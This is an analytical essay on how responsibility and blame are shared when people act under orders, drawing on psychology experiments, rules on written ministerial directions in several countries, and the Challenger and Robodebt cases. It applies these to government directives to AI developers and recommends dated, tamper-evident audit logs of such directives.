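The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think people follow harmful orders because they identify with the leader's cause. On this view, Milgram's volunteers gave what they thought were electric shocks because they believed in the research. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* describes an experiment in which Haslam and Reicher randomly divided men into guards and prisoners in a mock prison. The men did not simply conform to their roles. The prisoners came to identify with each other and successfully challenged the guards. A more equal system followed, but a committed group who disliked it planned a much harsher one.

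The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Shock Treatment* summarises work in which present-day observers read Milgram's descriptions of his experiments and estimated how far each version would make them identify with the scientist. Their estimates were higher for the versions in which more volunteers had obeyed. But Milgram never measured identification himself, so nobody knows what his volunteers felt. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly with an online version of the experiment. In two studies, people continued for longer if they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science, which they were expected to find less scientific. A third study did not find this effect.

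If Haslam and Reicher are right, an engineer at an AI firm might obey the agency's order because she also wants hospitals to have the model quickly. She would resemble Frankfurt's Jones, who is threatened but acts for his own reasons, and the order would be a poor excuse. An inquiry therefore can't assume that an order overcame people's judgement just because they obeyed it.

### Whether people feel less responsible under orders

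People who have caused harm have a motive to say they did not feel responsible. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, looked for a measure that would be harder to fake. Their volunteers worked in pairs and took turns being the victim. On each of 60 trials, one volunteer could press a key to earn a little money by taking money from the other or giving her a painful shock. A different key did no harm. In one condition the volunteer chose freely, and in the other the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

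In a study by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers pressed a key, heard a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimated the delay. Earlier experiments had found that people perceive this delay as shorter when they move voluntarily than when something else moves them, so the researchers treated a longer estimate as a sign that the volunteer felt less in control. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when volunteers chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. The difference did not depend on whether a particular order was to cause harm.

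In a second experiment, the researchers also asked volunteers how responsible they had felt. The average answer was 87 percent for free choices and 35 percent under orders. Most volunteers still felt some responsibility when they obeyed.

Later experiments have found a smaller effect on the perceived delay, or none. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, repeated the money version online with 45 people. They used recorded orders and an invented victim, so participants could not be retaliating for earlier losses. Participants estimated the delay at an average of 348 milliseconds when they chose freely and 370 when they followed orders, a gap about a third the size of the original. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the victim was real.

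In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), orders had no average effect on the estimates of 25 people in a brain scanner, but their ratings of their own responsibility fell by more than half. The ratings seem to be the more consistent result, although people can adjust them to avoid blame.

It is also unclear what the time estimates measure. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites evidence that people perceive a shorter delay whenever they see one event as causing another, whether or not anyone intended it. In June 2026, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reported a virtual-reality experiment that failed to reproduce the basic effect of voluntary movement on these estimates. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 experiment with civilians and officer cadets,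 found weak evidence that people felt less in control when they disobeyed an order than when they obeyed it. It is hard to believe that this feeling determines responsibility, because people would then deserve less credit for refusing to hurt someone than blame for agreeing to.

The science writer Mo Costandi reports that the researchers who ran the 2016 experiments wanted the law to focus more on people who give orders. That might be good policy, but the experiments only weakly support it. In *Only giving orders?*, people giving orders also showed less sense of control than people who chose and acted for themselves. If feeling less in control reduced a person's responsibility, the official and the engineer could both be less responsible. Patrick Haggard, one of the 2016 researchers, told Discover's *Milgram Revisited* that science can clarify how minds work but society has to choose its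 rules through its law.

The feeling of having less control matters more for preventing harm than for assigning blame afterwards. Caspar and colleagues suggest that a worker whose manager orders them to neglect safety rules may take bigger risks if they feel less in control. In the release case, an engineer who thinks of the release as the agency's might watch less carefully for attacks on the first night, though she would still be responsible for the monitoring.

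### Whom onlookers punish

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can avoid punishment by letting someone else make an unpopular decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with one player A, one B and two Cs. Each group divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The split could be fair, with 5 points for everyone, or unfair, with 9 each for A and B and 1 for each C. A could choose the split or hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterward, one of the Cs could give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

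In another version, A could let a die roll decide, with a 40 percent chance of the unfair split. The table shows how many points A and B lost on average when the split was unfair.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Points A lost | Points B lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A handed over the choice | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after A handed over the choice | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to B therefore cut A's punishment by more than two thirds. It was also A's most profitable option, because many Bs chose the unfair split. The students seem to have anticipated this. When the Cs could punish, 56 percent of As handed over the choice, compared with 17 percent when the Cs could not. In a version with ten rounds, the Cs did not become harsher on As who delegated, even as the Cs gained experience.

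Bartling and Fischbacher conclude that A delegates responsibility along with the decision, but they measured punishment, which shows only whom people blame. When A handed the choice to B, A lost 1.31 points to punishment if B chose unfairly and only 0.24 if B chose fairly. A had done the same thing with the same information in both cases, so the difference can hardly measure how badly A behaved. The experiment shows that A can deflect blame by delegating, but not that any responsibility moved to B.

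B also had more freedom than a firm under a binding order. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) studied a case closer to an order, in which the intermediary could not choose a fair outcome. People still punished the first player less for acting through the intermediary. They punished the intermediary more than if the first player had chosen directly when the intermediary could choose between two unfair outcomes, but not when it could only start a random draw. Suppose an agency orders a developer to release the flawed model to one of two groups of hospitals and lets it pick the group. People might blame the developer for picking, even though whichever group it picked would have been exposed to the flaw.

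Acting through an intermediary can reduce a person's punishment even when the intermediary can't be punished. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by the economist Lucas Coffman in which a player could keep money for himself by taking it from an intermediary, who then had less to share with a third person. Observers could punish only the first player, but they punished him less than if he had refused to share.

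The stakes were small. A student who angered the Cs could lose at most about $17, and nobody was hurt. The results may not carry over to a $100 million loss, where lawyers and journalists have much more reason to find out who arranged what.

### When people blame whoever gave the order

Other evidence suggests that people blame the person higher up. In an experiment described in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another installed it. Participants thought the company that made the decisions was more responsible.

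The researchers then varied whether an action's result was good or bad. People blamed the party that made the decision for a bad result but did not praise it for a good one. They did not show this difference when judging the party that carried out the decision. The researchers took this as a sign that people apply moral standards less strongly to those who carry out decisions.

This result is compatible with the Zurich experiment. In both, people mainly blamed whoever they thought had made the decision, which was B in the game and the first company in the oil rig example. In the release case, the agency and the firm would therefore each have a reason to say the other made the decision.

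People may also sympathise with someone who carried out an order, even after a terrible crime. In 1971 a US court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, though he said he had been following orders. Digital History, a University of Houston website, reproduces two polls about the verdict. In a telephone poll of 522 American adults, 11 percent approved of the verdict and 70 percent thought Calley was a scapegoat for people above him. In a Harris poll of 1,600 adults in April 1971, 24 percent agreed with the verdict and 65 percent disagreed.

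In the telephone poll, 56 percent disapproved of the verdict because they thought many others shared responsibility, and 15 percent because they thought no crime had taken place. Someone in the larger group could have believed that Calley was fully to blame and that his superiors should have been tried with him, so the polls do not show that most Americans thought he was blameless. In the terms used for the release case, that person would be sharing responsibility among Calley and his superiors rather than transferring it to them.

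Using a messenger can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott ran a game in which either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced how much money the others would get. When there was room to shift blame, people punished both of them more for an unfair decision if the spokesperson announced it than if the decision maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. An agency that leaves the firm to announce a risky release on its behalf might therefore make customers angrier with both.

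None of these experiments involved a government directing an AI developer, and most studied individuals dividing small sums of money. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) describes existing knowledge as limited even on the general question of how people assign blame along a chain of actions.

### How people divide blame within a group

People may judge as though one party's guilt reduces another's, even though philosophers such as Kaiserman reject that idea. In *Spreading the blame* (2010), Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked 69 participants to play a game with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10.

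In one version, the team lost if anyone's answer was wrong by more than two. Suppose John is wrong by four, Toby by three, and the others by two or less. Neither John nor Toby could have saved the team alone, so a theory that holds people responsible only if they made a difference would give both of them 0. Chockler and Halpern's formula is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other answers that would have to change before a person's own became decisive. For John and Toby, N is 1, so each gets 5 out of 10.

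The formula predicted people's ratings better than the alternatives, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the theory about making a difference and 0.42 for a rule that based responsibility on the size of each player's error. So people seem to hold someone less responsible when another person's mistake was also enough to cause the loss. However, every team had four players, so the experiment does not show how each person's blame changes with group size. The ratings also concerned counting mistakes, for which nobody's intentions mattered.

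If jurors reasoned this way about the release case, the instruction alone would not help the firm much, because the formula gives both the agency and the firm the highest score if each was necessary for the release.

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *Finding fault* that blame also depends on how people's tasks fit together. In their three experiments, when a player failed and a teammate succeeded, participants blamed the player more if the teammate's success counted only if the player also succeeded. They blamed the player less if the teammate was a substitute. Suppose a model is secure only if the developer's safeguard and the agency's monitoring both work. If the monitoring works and the safeguard fails, people would probably blame the developer heavily, because its failure wasted the agency's success.

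### How officials avoid blame

Political scientists have studied these reactions because politicians try to anticipate them. Kent Weaver argued in the 1980s that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters respond more strongly to failures than to successes. Christopher Hood later described "agency strategies", in which politicians delegate a service so that whoever runs it will take the blame if it fails, and "blame reversion", in which the blame returns to the politician anyway.

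James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, tested whether politicians can avoid blame for a service by contracting it out. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of dangerously damaged streets in an imaginary town. Each participant then received one of four descriptions of who managed the repairs and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the local politicians were to blame.

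| What participants learned | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75 |
| Politicians managed them | 81 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76 |
| A private company managed them | 78 |

Handing the repairs to an internal unit reduced blame by a statistically significant 4 points compared with politicians managing the repairs themselves. The 3-point reduction for a private company was not significant. The difference between the two reductions was not significant either, so these results do not prove that using a company reduces blame less than using an internal unit.

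*A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study with 3,600 people and found that contracting out reduced blame of politicians. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West. *Citizen Attributions of Blame* (Marvel and Girth, 2016) found only mixed support for the idea that using contractors, or adding layers between politicians and a service, protects politicians from blame.

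The English politicians gained far less from delegating than the players in Zurich did. This may be because the players gave up the whole decision, while the politicians were still responsible for the town's streets and funded the repairs. An agency that directs an AI firm may be in a similar position to the politicians, since people can ask why it intervened at all.

Several ways of avoiding blame could suit an official who wants a model released:

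- **Giving a vague instruction.** The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that legislators give regulators broad mandates partly to disguise their own responsibility for the results. An official who tells a firm to release its model "responsibly" can later complain that the firm did it irresponsibly.
- **Making the decision hard to trace.** James and colleagues cite research on legislators who do this when they pass unpopular laws. An official could make a telephone call instead of issuing an order.
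- **Holding an inquiry.** In some circumstances, public inquiries have shifted blame from British ministers to the agencies below them. An inquiry into the attack might concentrate on the firm's safeguard if its terms of reference did not mention the instruction.

Claiming credit for a decision makes these tactics harder to use. In the English experiment, telling people that politicians managed the repairs raised blame by 5 points compared with telling them nothing. Lutnick took a similar risk when he announced his department's part in approving Fable 5, because people may remember the approval if someone misuses the model. Clayton's statement that developers are responsible for what their products do would be safer for an official, but it could still be true.

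Firms can also use the government to avoid blame, as when a chief executive seeks a government order as cover for a release. Bartling and Fischbacher describe similar tactics. They quote a consulting firm that advertised interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers could start "untainted". They also describe the economist Roland Vaubel's claim that governments use the International Monetary Fund to avoid blame. A government that wants to cut spending can accept a loan with strict conditions and then tell voters that the Fund insisted on the cuts.

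## Rules that require instructions and objections in writing

Some governments require written instructions from superiors and written objections from subordinates, to try to stop officials from concealing their decisions by giving instructions by telephone. These rules differ in how much responsibility they remove from the person who obeys.

### Ministerial directions in Britain

Every British government department has an *accounting officer*, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for how the department uses public money. Ministers decide policy, but HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the manual for these officers, forbids them to accept a minister's plan without examining it. The June 2025 edition sets four tests:

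1. Regularity: the plan has a legal basis, and Parliament and the Treasury have authorised the spending.
2. Propriety: the plan meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's procedures.
3. Value for money: the plan is good value for the public finances as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing.
4. Feasibility: officials can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

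If a plan fails a test, the officer first looks for a way to change it. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written order, called a *ministerial direction*, and specify which test the plan fails. A minister who gives the order orally must promptly confirm it in writing. The officer then has to follow the order "without further ado" and send the letters to the Treasury, the head of the National Audit Office and two parliamentary committees. The department also publishes the letters unless the public interest requires secrecy, but the head of the National Audit Office and the committees receive copies even then.

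The government used this procedure in September 2025, after a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The company asked UK Export Finance, a government body that supports exporters, to guarantee a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion. Tim Reid, the body's chief executive, told the business secretary in a letter (UK Export Finance, 2025) that he considered the risk acceptable. But the guarantee would commit more to one company than the limits agreed with the Treasury allowed. It therefore failed the regularity test, and Reid would proceed only on a written instruction.

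The business secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the instruction the next day. In *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)*, Kyle (2025) acknowledged Reid's concern but cited the national interest. JLR employed 34,000 people in Britain, and its suppliers employed around 120,000 more. Kyle had obtained the Chancellor's consent in principle.

These two letters show who decided to exceed the limits. The public had to wait a month to see them, until the government published *Government supports Jaguar Land Rover through provision of a guarantee* (2025) on 27 October. Parliament did not get its usual notice. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* (2025), the government blamed urgency for the short notice and an administrative error for a missing document.

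### What a ministerial direction moves

A direction makes the minister answerable for the decision instead of the official. If Jaguar Land Rover had defaulted, Kyle would have had to defend the choice to go beyond the normal limits, although a committee could still have asked Reid to explain Kyle's reasons.

The officer keeps other responsibilities. According to HM Treasury, a direction does not permit unlawful action or stop a court from finding that the action was unlawful. It therefore gives less protection than the certification given to American telephone companies under the 2008 immunity. The officer also remains responsible for carrying out the plan properly. Kyle told Reid to complete the checks on the loan and get the Treasury's final consent before putting the guarantee in place. An officer must consider asking for a new direction if circumstances change, so the original direction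 may not cover a decision to extend the plan.

A ministerial direction is a kind of invited directive, because the officer asks for it. But to get one, the officer must write down what is wrong with the plan. The chief executive who hid the safety flaw and asked a friendly official for an order would have had to disclose the flaw to use this procedure honestly.

An officer who asks for a direction may still agree with the minister. When the government took control of British Steel's blast furnaces in April 2025, the department's top civil servant agreed with the decision. *British Steel* (Markson, 2025) reports that he asked for a direction because he could not vouch for the plan's value for money or feasibility. An inquiry should therefore read the officer's letter before treating a direction as proof that the minister overruled expert advice.

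### How often officials ask for directions

Ministers issued 104 known directions between 1990 and April 2024, or about three a year. One authorised £500 of travel, while others authorised tens of billions of pounds during the pandemic. *Directions overview* counts 20 in 2020 and no more than nine in any other year from 1990 to 2022. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that individual directions may receive less scrutiny when ministers issue so many.

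The true total may be higher. According to the government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, departments have been expected to publish directions only since 2011, and there were none to publish from then until 2014. An MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, and Murray (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers* that it does not publish that information. Temporary secrecy can be sensible. If creditors learned that officials considered a rescue poor value, they might demand their money at once and cause the collapse the rescue was meant to prevent.

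Officials do not put all their objections in writing. Prospect's *No minister what ministerial directions tell us about how government works* suggests that asking for a direction may limit a civil servant's career, while ministers rarely suffer for giving one. In 2016 the National Audit Office identified projects with serious risks to value for money for which nobody had requested a direction, including a failed reorganisation of fire service control rooms. Officials may have changed the minister's mind in private or decided that objecting was not worth the trouble, so the lack of a direction does not show that they were content.

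### The German duty to object

A German federal civil servant can shed more responsibility than a British accounting officer can. Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act begins by making officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do at work. It then gives them a way to contest an order:

1. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must immediately tell their direct superior.
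2. If the superior stands by the order and the official still has doubts, the official must go to the next superior up.
3. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out, but no longer bears responsibility for its lawfulness. The official can insist on having the confirmation in writing.

If waiting for the second superior would be dangerous, the official may have to act on the first superior's instruction alone, and the Act protects the official in the same way.

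The protection does not apply if the order violates human dignity, or if carrying it out would be a criminal or regulatory offence and the official can recognise this. The second exception resembles the Rome Statute's rule on manifestly unlawful orders, but covers conduct much less serious than war crimes.

Section 63 transfers responsibility only for whether the order was lawful. Suppose two superiors confirm an order to demolish a house, and a court later finds that the agency had misread the planning law. The official who arranged the demolition should not face discipline for that mistake. But if the official sent the bulldozer to the wrong address, the confirmation would not protect them, because the order was for a different house.

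The Act cannot settle whether the official is morally to blame. Estlund might accept the official's obedience if both superiors had honestly considered the objection. If they had confirmed the order without reading the objection, the official would have the same legal protection but a weaker moral case.

Section 63 also covers only objections about lawfulness. An official who thinks that releasing an AI model is legal but dangerous could not use it to shed responsibility for the danger. The British tests are broader, but they were designed for public spending. An accounting officer could raise the flaw in the release case if it made a government purchase poor value, but might have no grounds to object if the agency was spending nothing.

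### Oral orders in India

In 2013 India's Supreme Court considered officials who obey unwritten instructions. T.S.R. Subramanian, a former head of the civil service, and other retired officials had brought the case to protect civil servants from political interference.

The court held in *T.S.R. Subramanian v. Union of India* that civil servants should not act on oral instructions alone. An official who does act on one should record it in the file, because otherwise nobody can tell later whose decision it was. The judges also thought unrecorded orders could defeat the public's right to government information, since citizens cannot request documents that do not exist.

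Rules for India's senior civil servants already required superiors to confirm oral directions in writing, and required subordinates to ask for that confirmation. The court told state governments to adopt similar rules within three months.

Recording an oral order gives the official evidence that someone else made the decision, and exposes the superior to questions about it. It does not release the official from any duty, including the duties to refuse to commit a crime and to take care in carrying out the order.

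An entry in the file is also only one person's account, and a minister can deny having said what the official wrote. A note made on the day and sent to the minister is therefore better evidence than one the official keeps. And officials who want to avoid blame may ask for orders on matters they should decide themselves. The conduct rules for India's central government employees do not let them evade responsibility by requesting unnecessary instructions.

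### Published directives to public companies in Canada

A government that owns a company can order it to do things a private owner would not, such as keep an unprofitable service open. If the orders are secret, the public may blame the directors for the losses.

Canada's Financial Administration Act lets the cabinet give a formal directive to a *Crown corporation*, a company owned by the federal government, when the cabinet considers this to be in the public interest. The responsible minister must first consult the company's board, then present the directive to both houses of Parliament within 15 sitting days. If early publication would harm the company's commercial interests or the country's, the minister can wait until the company has carried out the directive.

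The directors must implement the directive promptly and efficiently. If they do so honestly and with reasonable care, they are not accountable for the consequences. The Act also treats compliance with the directive as in the company's best interests, so nobody can accuse the directors of betraying the company for obeying it.

This rule separates the decision from its execution more clearly than the others do. If the developer in the release case were a Crown corporation and received a formal directive to release the model, the cabinet would answer for that decision. The directors would still answer for leaving the model unmonitored if a prudent board would have monitored it. The rule protects the directors only if the directive is formal, so a minister's telephone call to the chairman would not be enough.

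### The recommendation to launch Challenger

Written records can still mislead people about who objected. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a private company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA about the next morning's launch. They feared that the cold would make the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, too stiff to work properly. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight.

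NASA's managers challenged this advice. One said he was appalled by it, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They also objected on technical grounds, because gas had got past a seal on a much warmer flight. Thiokol's managers asked for a short break to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch.

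NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, would not sign it, so a vice president in Utah, Joe Kilminster, signed and faxed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The fax identified who had made the recommendation and stated that the seals would be colder and take longer to seal than on any earlier flight. But it listed the technical points under the words "engineering assessment" and left out the engineers' opposition and the company's first recommendation. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the engineers supported the launch.

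The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster learned about the engineers' objections to the launch from testimony, notes and earlier memos. Six months before the launch, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a failure of the booster rocket's joint could kill people. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position and recommended the launch at NASA's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections.

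NASA's pressure did not transfer responsibility from Thiokol. One of the NASA managers who attacked Thiokol's advice not to launch also said that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating that advice, even if it feared for its next contract. NASA's managers were responsible too, because they pressed the company to change its advice and did not tell their superiors about the dispute.

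Nobody faced criminal charges. Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without admitting liability. It also paid 60 percent of the roughly $7.7 million in settlements with the families of four crew members, and the government paid the rest. The company moved McDonald to a different job after he testified, but when members of Congress objected, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

NASA already required a signature before the Challenger launch, so a rule requiring one would not have solved the problem. A rule that the engineers' conclusion, in their own words, must go to the officials who made the final decision would have helped more. The engineers could also have made a better case by comparing flights with and without seal damage, as the commission later did, instead of concentrating on the damaged ones. The commission found damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or colder, but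 on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

### Legal advice in Australia's Robodebt scheme

In the Robodebt affair, officials held written warnings that did not reach the people who needed them. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. The records showed annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The government often spread the annual figure evenly across the year and asked people to disprove the result.

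Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights would give an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. The person would appear to have hidden that income while on benefits, and might receive a demand for money they did not owe.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law. Early in 2015 another department, Human Services, told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The version of the plan that went to the cabinet said no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023 found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding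 and said he had relied on his officials' advice.

Officials received another warning in 2018, when a private law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finalise it. The Royal Commission criticised the practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft, which let officials treat the question as still open. It also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

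The surviving documents showed that lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. The documents were less useful for explaining why the proposal changed, so the commission had to question officials, who often could not remember. The commission recommended standards for recording important decisions and discussions in the public service.

The records also affected how much the victims received. The government had settled a class action by repaying about A$750 million and adding A$112 million in compensation. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 had not seen proof that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. After the Royal Commission published its evidence, the claimants tried to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

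Holding individuals to account was harder. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

The British procedure might have exposed the problem earlier. An accounting officer who knew about the 2014 advice would have had to tell the minister that the scheme failed the regularity test. If the minister had insisted on proceeding, his direction and the officer's objection would have gone to the auditor. However, the direction would not have made the debts lawful, and the procedure would not have worked if nobody had shown the accounting officer the advice.

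### Why these rules do not automatically reach private firms

HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025) letter to accounting officers confirms that the British manual applies to central government bodies. Section 63 applies to German federal civil servants, the Indian judgment to civil servants, and the Canadian provisions to government-owned companies. None of them covers a private AI developer. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, none of these rules required the department to answer Anthropic's objections or publish the order.

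A rule for officials may still produce a record of what a firm asked for. Reid wrote in his letter that Jaguar Land Rover, a private company, had requested the guarantee. But he wrote the letter because he was responsible for public money. If a minister telephoned a developer and asked it to delay a model, there might be nothing for an accounting officer to approve.

A government can extend some of these duties to firms by contract. NASA required its contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly, which is partly why Thiokol's position mattered so much. An AI developer could ask for a contract term that requires the agency to confirm its instructions in writing and reply to safety objections. Without such a term or a statute, the firm can keep its own record but cannot require the official to sign anything.

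Giving firms the German official's protection without the official's duty would also be a mistake. Section 63 releases officials from responsibility because they must carry out a confirmed order, whereas a developer can refuse a request even if it is confirmed in writing.

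## Keeping and testing a record of government directives at an AI developer

A developer can't make an official sign anything, but it can keep an *audit trail*, a dated record of who instructed, advised, objected and decided, which other people, possibly hostile, can check later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. That lawsuit concerns OpenAI's own conduct, but a developer that blamed a government directive in such a case would have to produce evidence of the directive.

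### What an entry should contain

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The directive's exact words | Did the government require the very thing that caused the harm? |
| The sender and the legal power they cited | Could this person give a binding order? |
| The times when the directive arrived and the firm acted | Did the directive come before the firm's decision? |
| The options the directive left open | Could the firm have obeyed more safely? |
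| The safety team's advice, in its own words | What did the firm know about the danger? |
| The warning to the agency, with proof of receipt | Did the agency know about the danger too? |
| The decision, the reasons and the person who made it | Who must explain it? |
| What the firm wanted before the directive | Did the directive change anything? |

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June shows why a directive's exact words matter. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters report in the same newspaper, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he noted a risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy the models. Bloomberg and Reuters had both seen a copy of the letter. Anthropic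 complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. All three descriptions could be accurate if Lutnick named a risk without giving any facts, but someone who had read only one of them could easily misjudge how well he had explained himself.

The letter also left Anthropic some options. It required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, and the company could apply for one. Anthropic shut out Americans as well, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports the company's explanation that blocking only foreigners was not technically feasible at short notice. If an American customer sued, the best evidence for that explanation would be a note the engineers wrote that same evening, describing what they had considered and why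 it would not work.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, one over emerging technologies and one over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Export control experts told Reuters that customers generally use AI models remotely, and that the regulations do not control remote use. A firm can't settle in an evening whether the cited powers cover such use, but it can record which powers the official cited so that a court can decide later.

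Anthropic recorded that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the government had given only "verbal evidence" of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A good entry would also name the officials who described the evidence and record what they said, since there may be no other written account.

The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 is harder to reconstruct. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes it to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, describes confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge, because the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier. She also cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by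 customer". OpenAI said publicly that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request.

The White House gave a different account in July. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the government had given OpenAI permission to release the model more widely, and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation in a related access programme voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disagreed. An inquiry could test these accounts if OpenAI had kept the request itself, the list of customers it submitted, any names that officials rejected, and a note of what officials said would happen if it refused. A rejected name would show that officials did more than receive a list, though OpenAI might still have been free to ignore the rejection.

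OpenAI had its own reason to agree to the short delay, which it believed was "the strongest path to broader availability", according to Fortune. To find out how much the request changed the launch, an inquiry would need OpenAI's launch plan from before officials first objected. A developer should therefore file its release plans at fixed points, such as the end of each round of testing, whether or not officials have contacted it.

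The entry must also name the person who decided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision after receiving recommendations from an internal advisory group. The entry should say which of them decided. A signature shows that the person approved the release but not that they understood the danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes testing this with written questions. One has the decision maker imagine that the decision proves unsafe six months later and describe what they might have misjudged. A chief executive could have an assistant write the answer, but she would then have signed a description of the risk and could hardly claim that nobody had told her about it.

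### How a tamper-evident log works

After an attack, a firm has a motive to rewrite its record. A *tamper-evident log* lets other people detect such changes, though it does not prevent them. It relies on *hashes*, which are short codes that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same hash.

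In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a chain of three entries for the release case, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10. The agency's order arrives. | None | 7f3a |
| 2 | 11:40. The firm warns the agency that attackers can bypass the safeguard. | 7f3a | c218 |
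| 3 | 16:05. The chief executive approves the release. | c218 | 5e90 |

Suppose the 11:40 warning originally mentioned only "some concerns about timing", and after the attack a manager replaced it with the stronger wording in the table. The hash of entry 2 would change from 41bd to c218. Entry 3 would still contain 41bd, so anyone who recalculated the hashes would see that someone had changed entry 2.

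However, a manager who controls the whole log can also put c218 into entry 3 and recalculate its hash, which makes the new chain consistent. The manager could also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI systems used in genetic design, therefore recommends that an outside party hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If the firm's insurer received the original chain's final hash and a count of three entries at 5 p.m. on the day of the release, it could detect either change.

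A log that stays inside the firm offers much less protection. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people who rely on such a log still have to trust whoever runs it.

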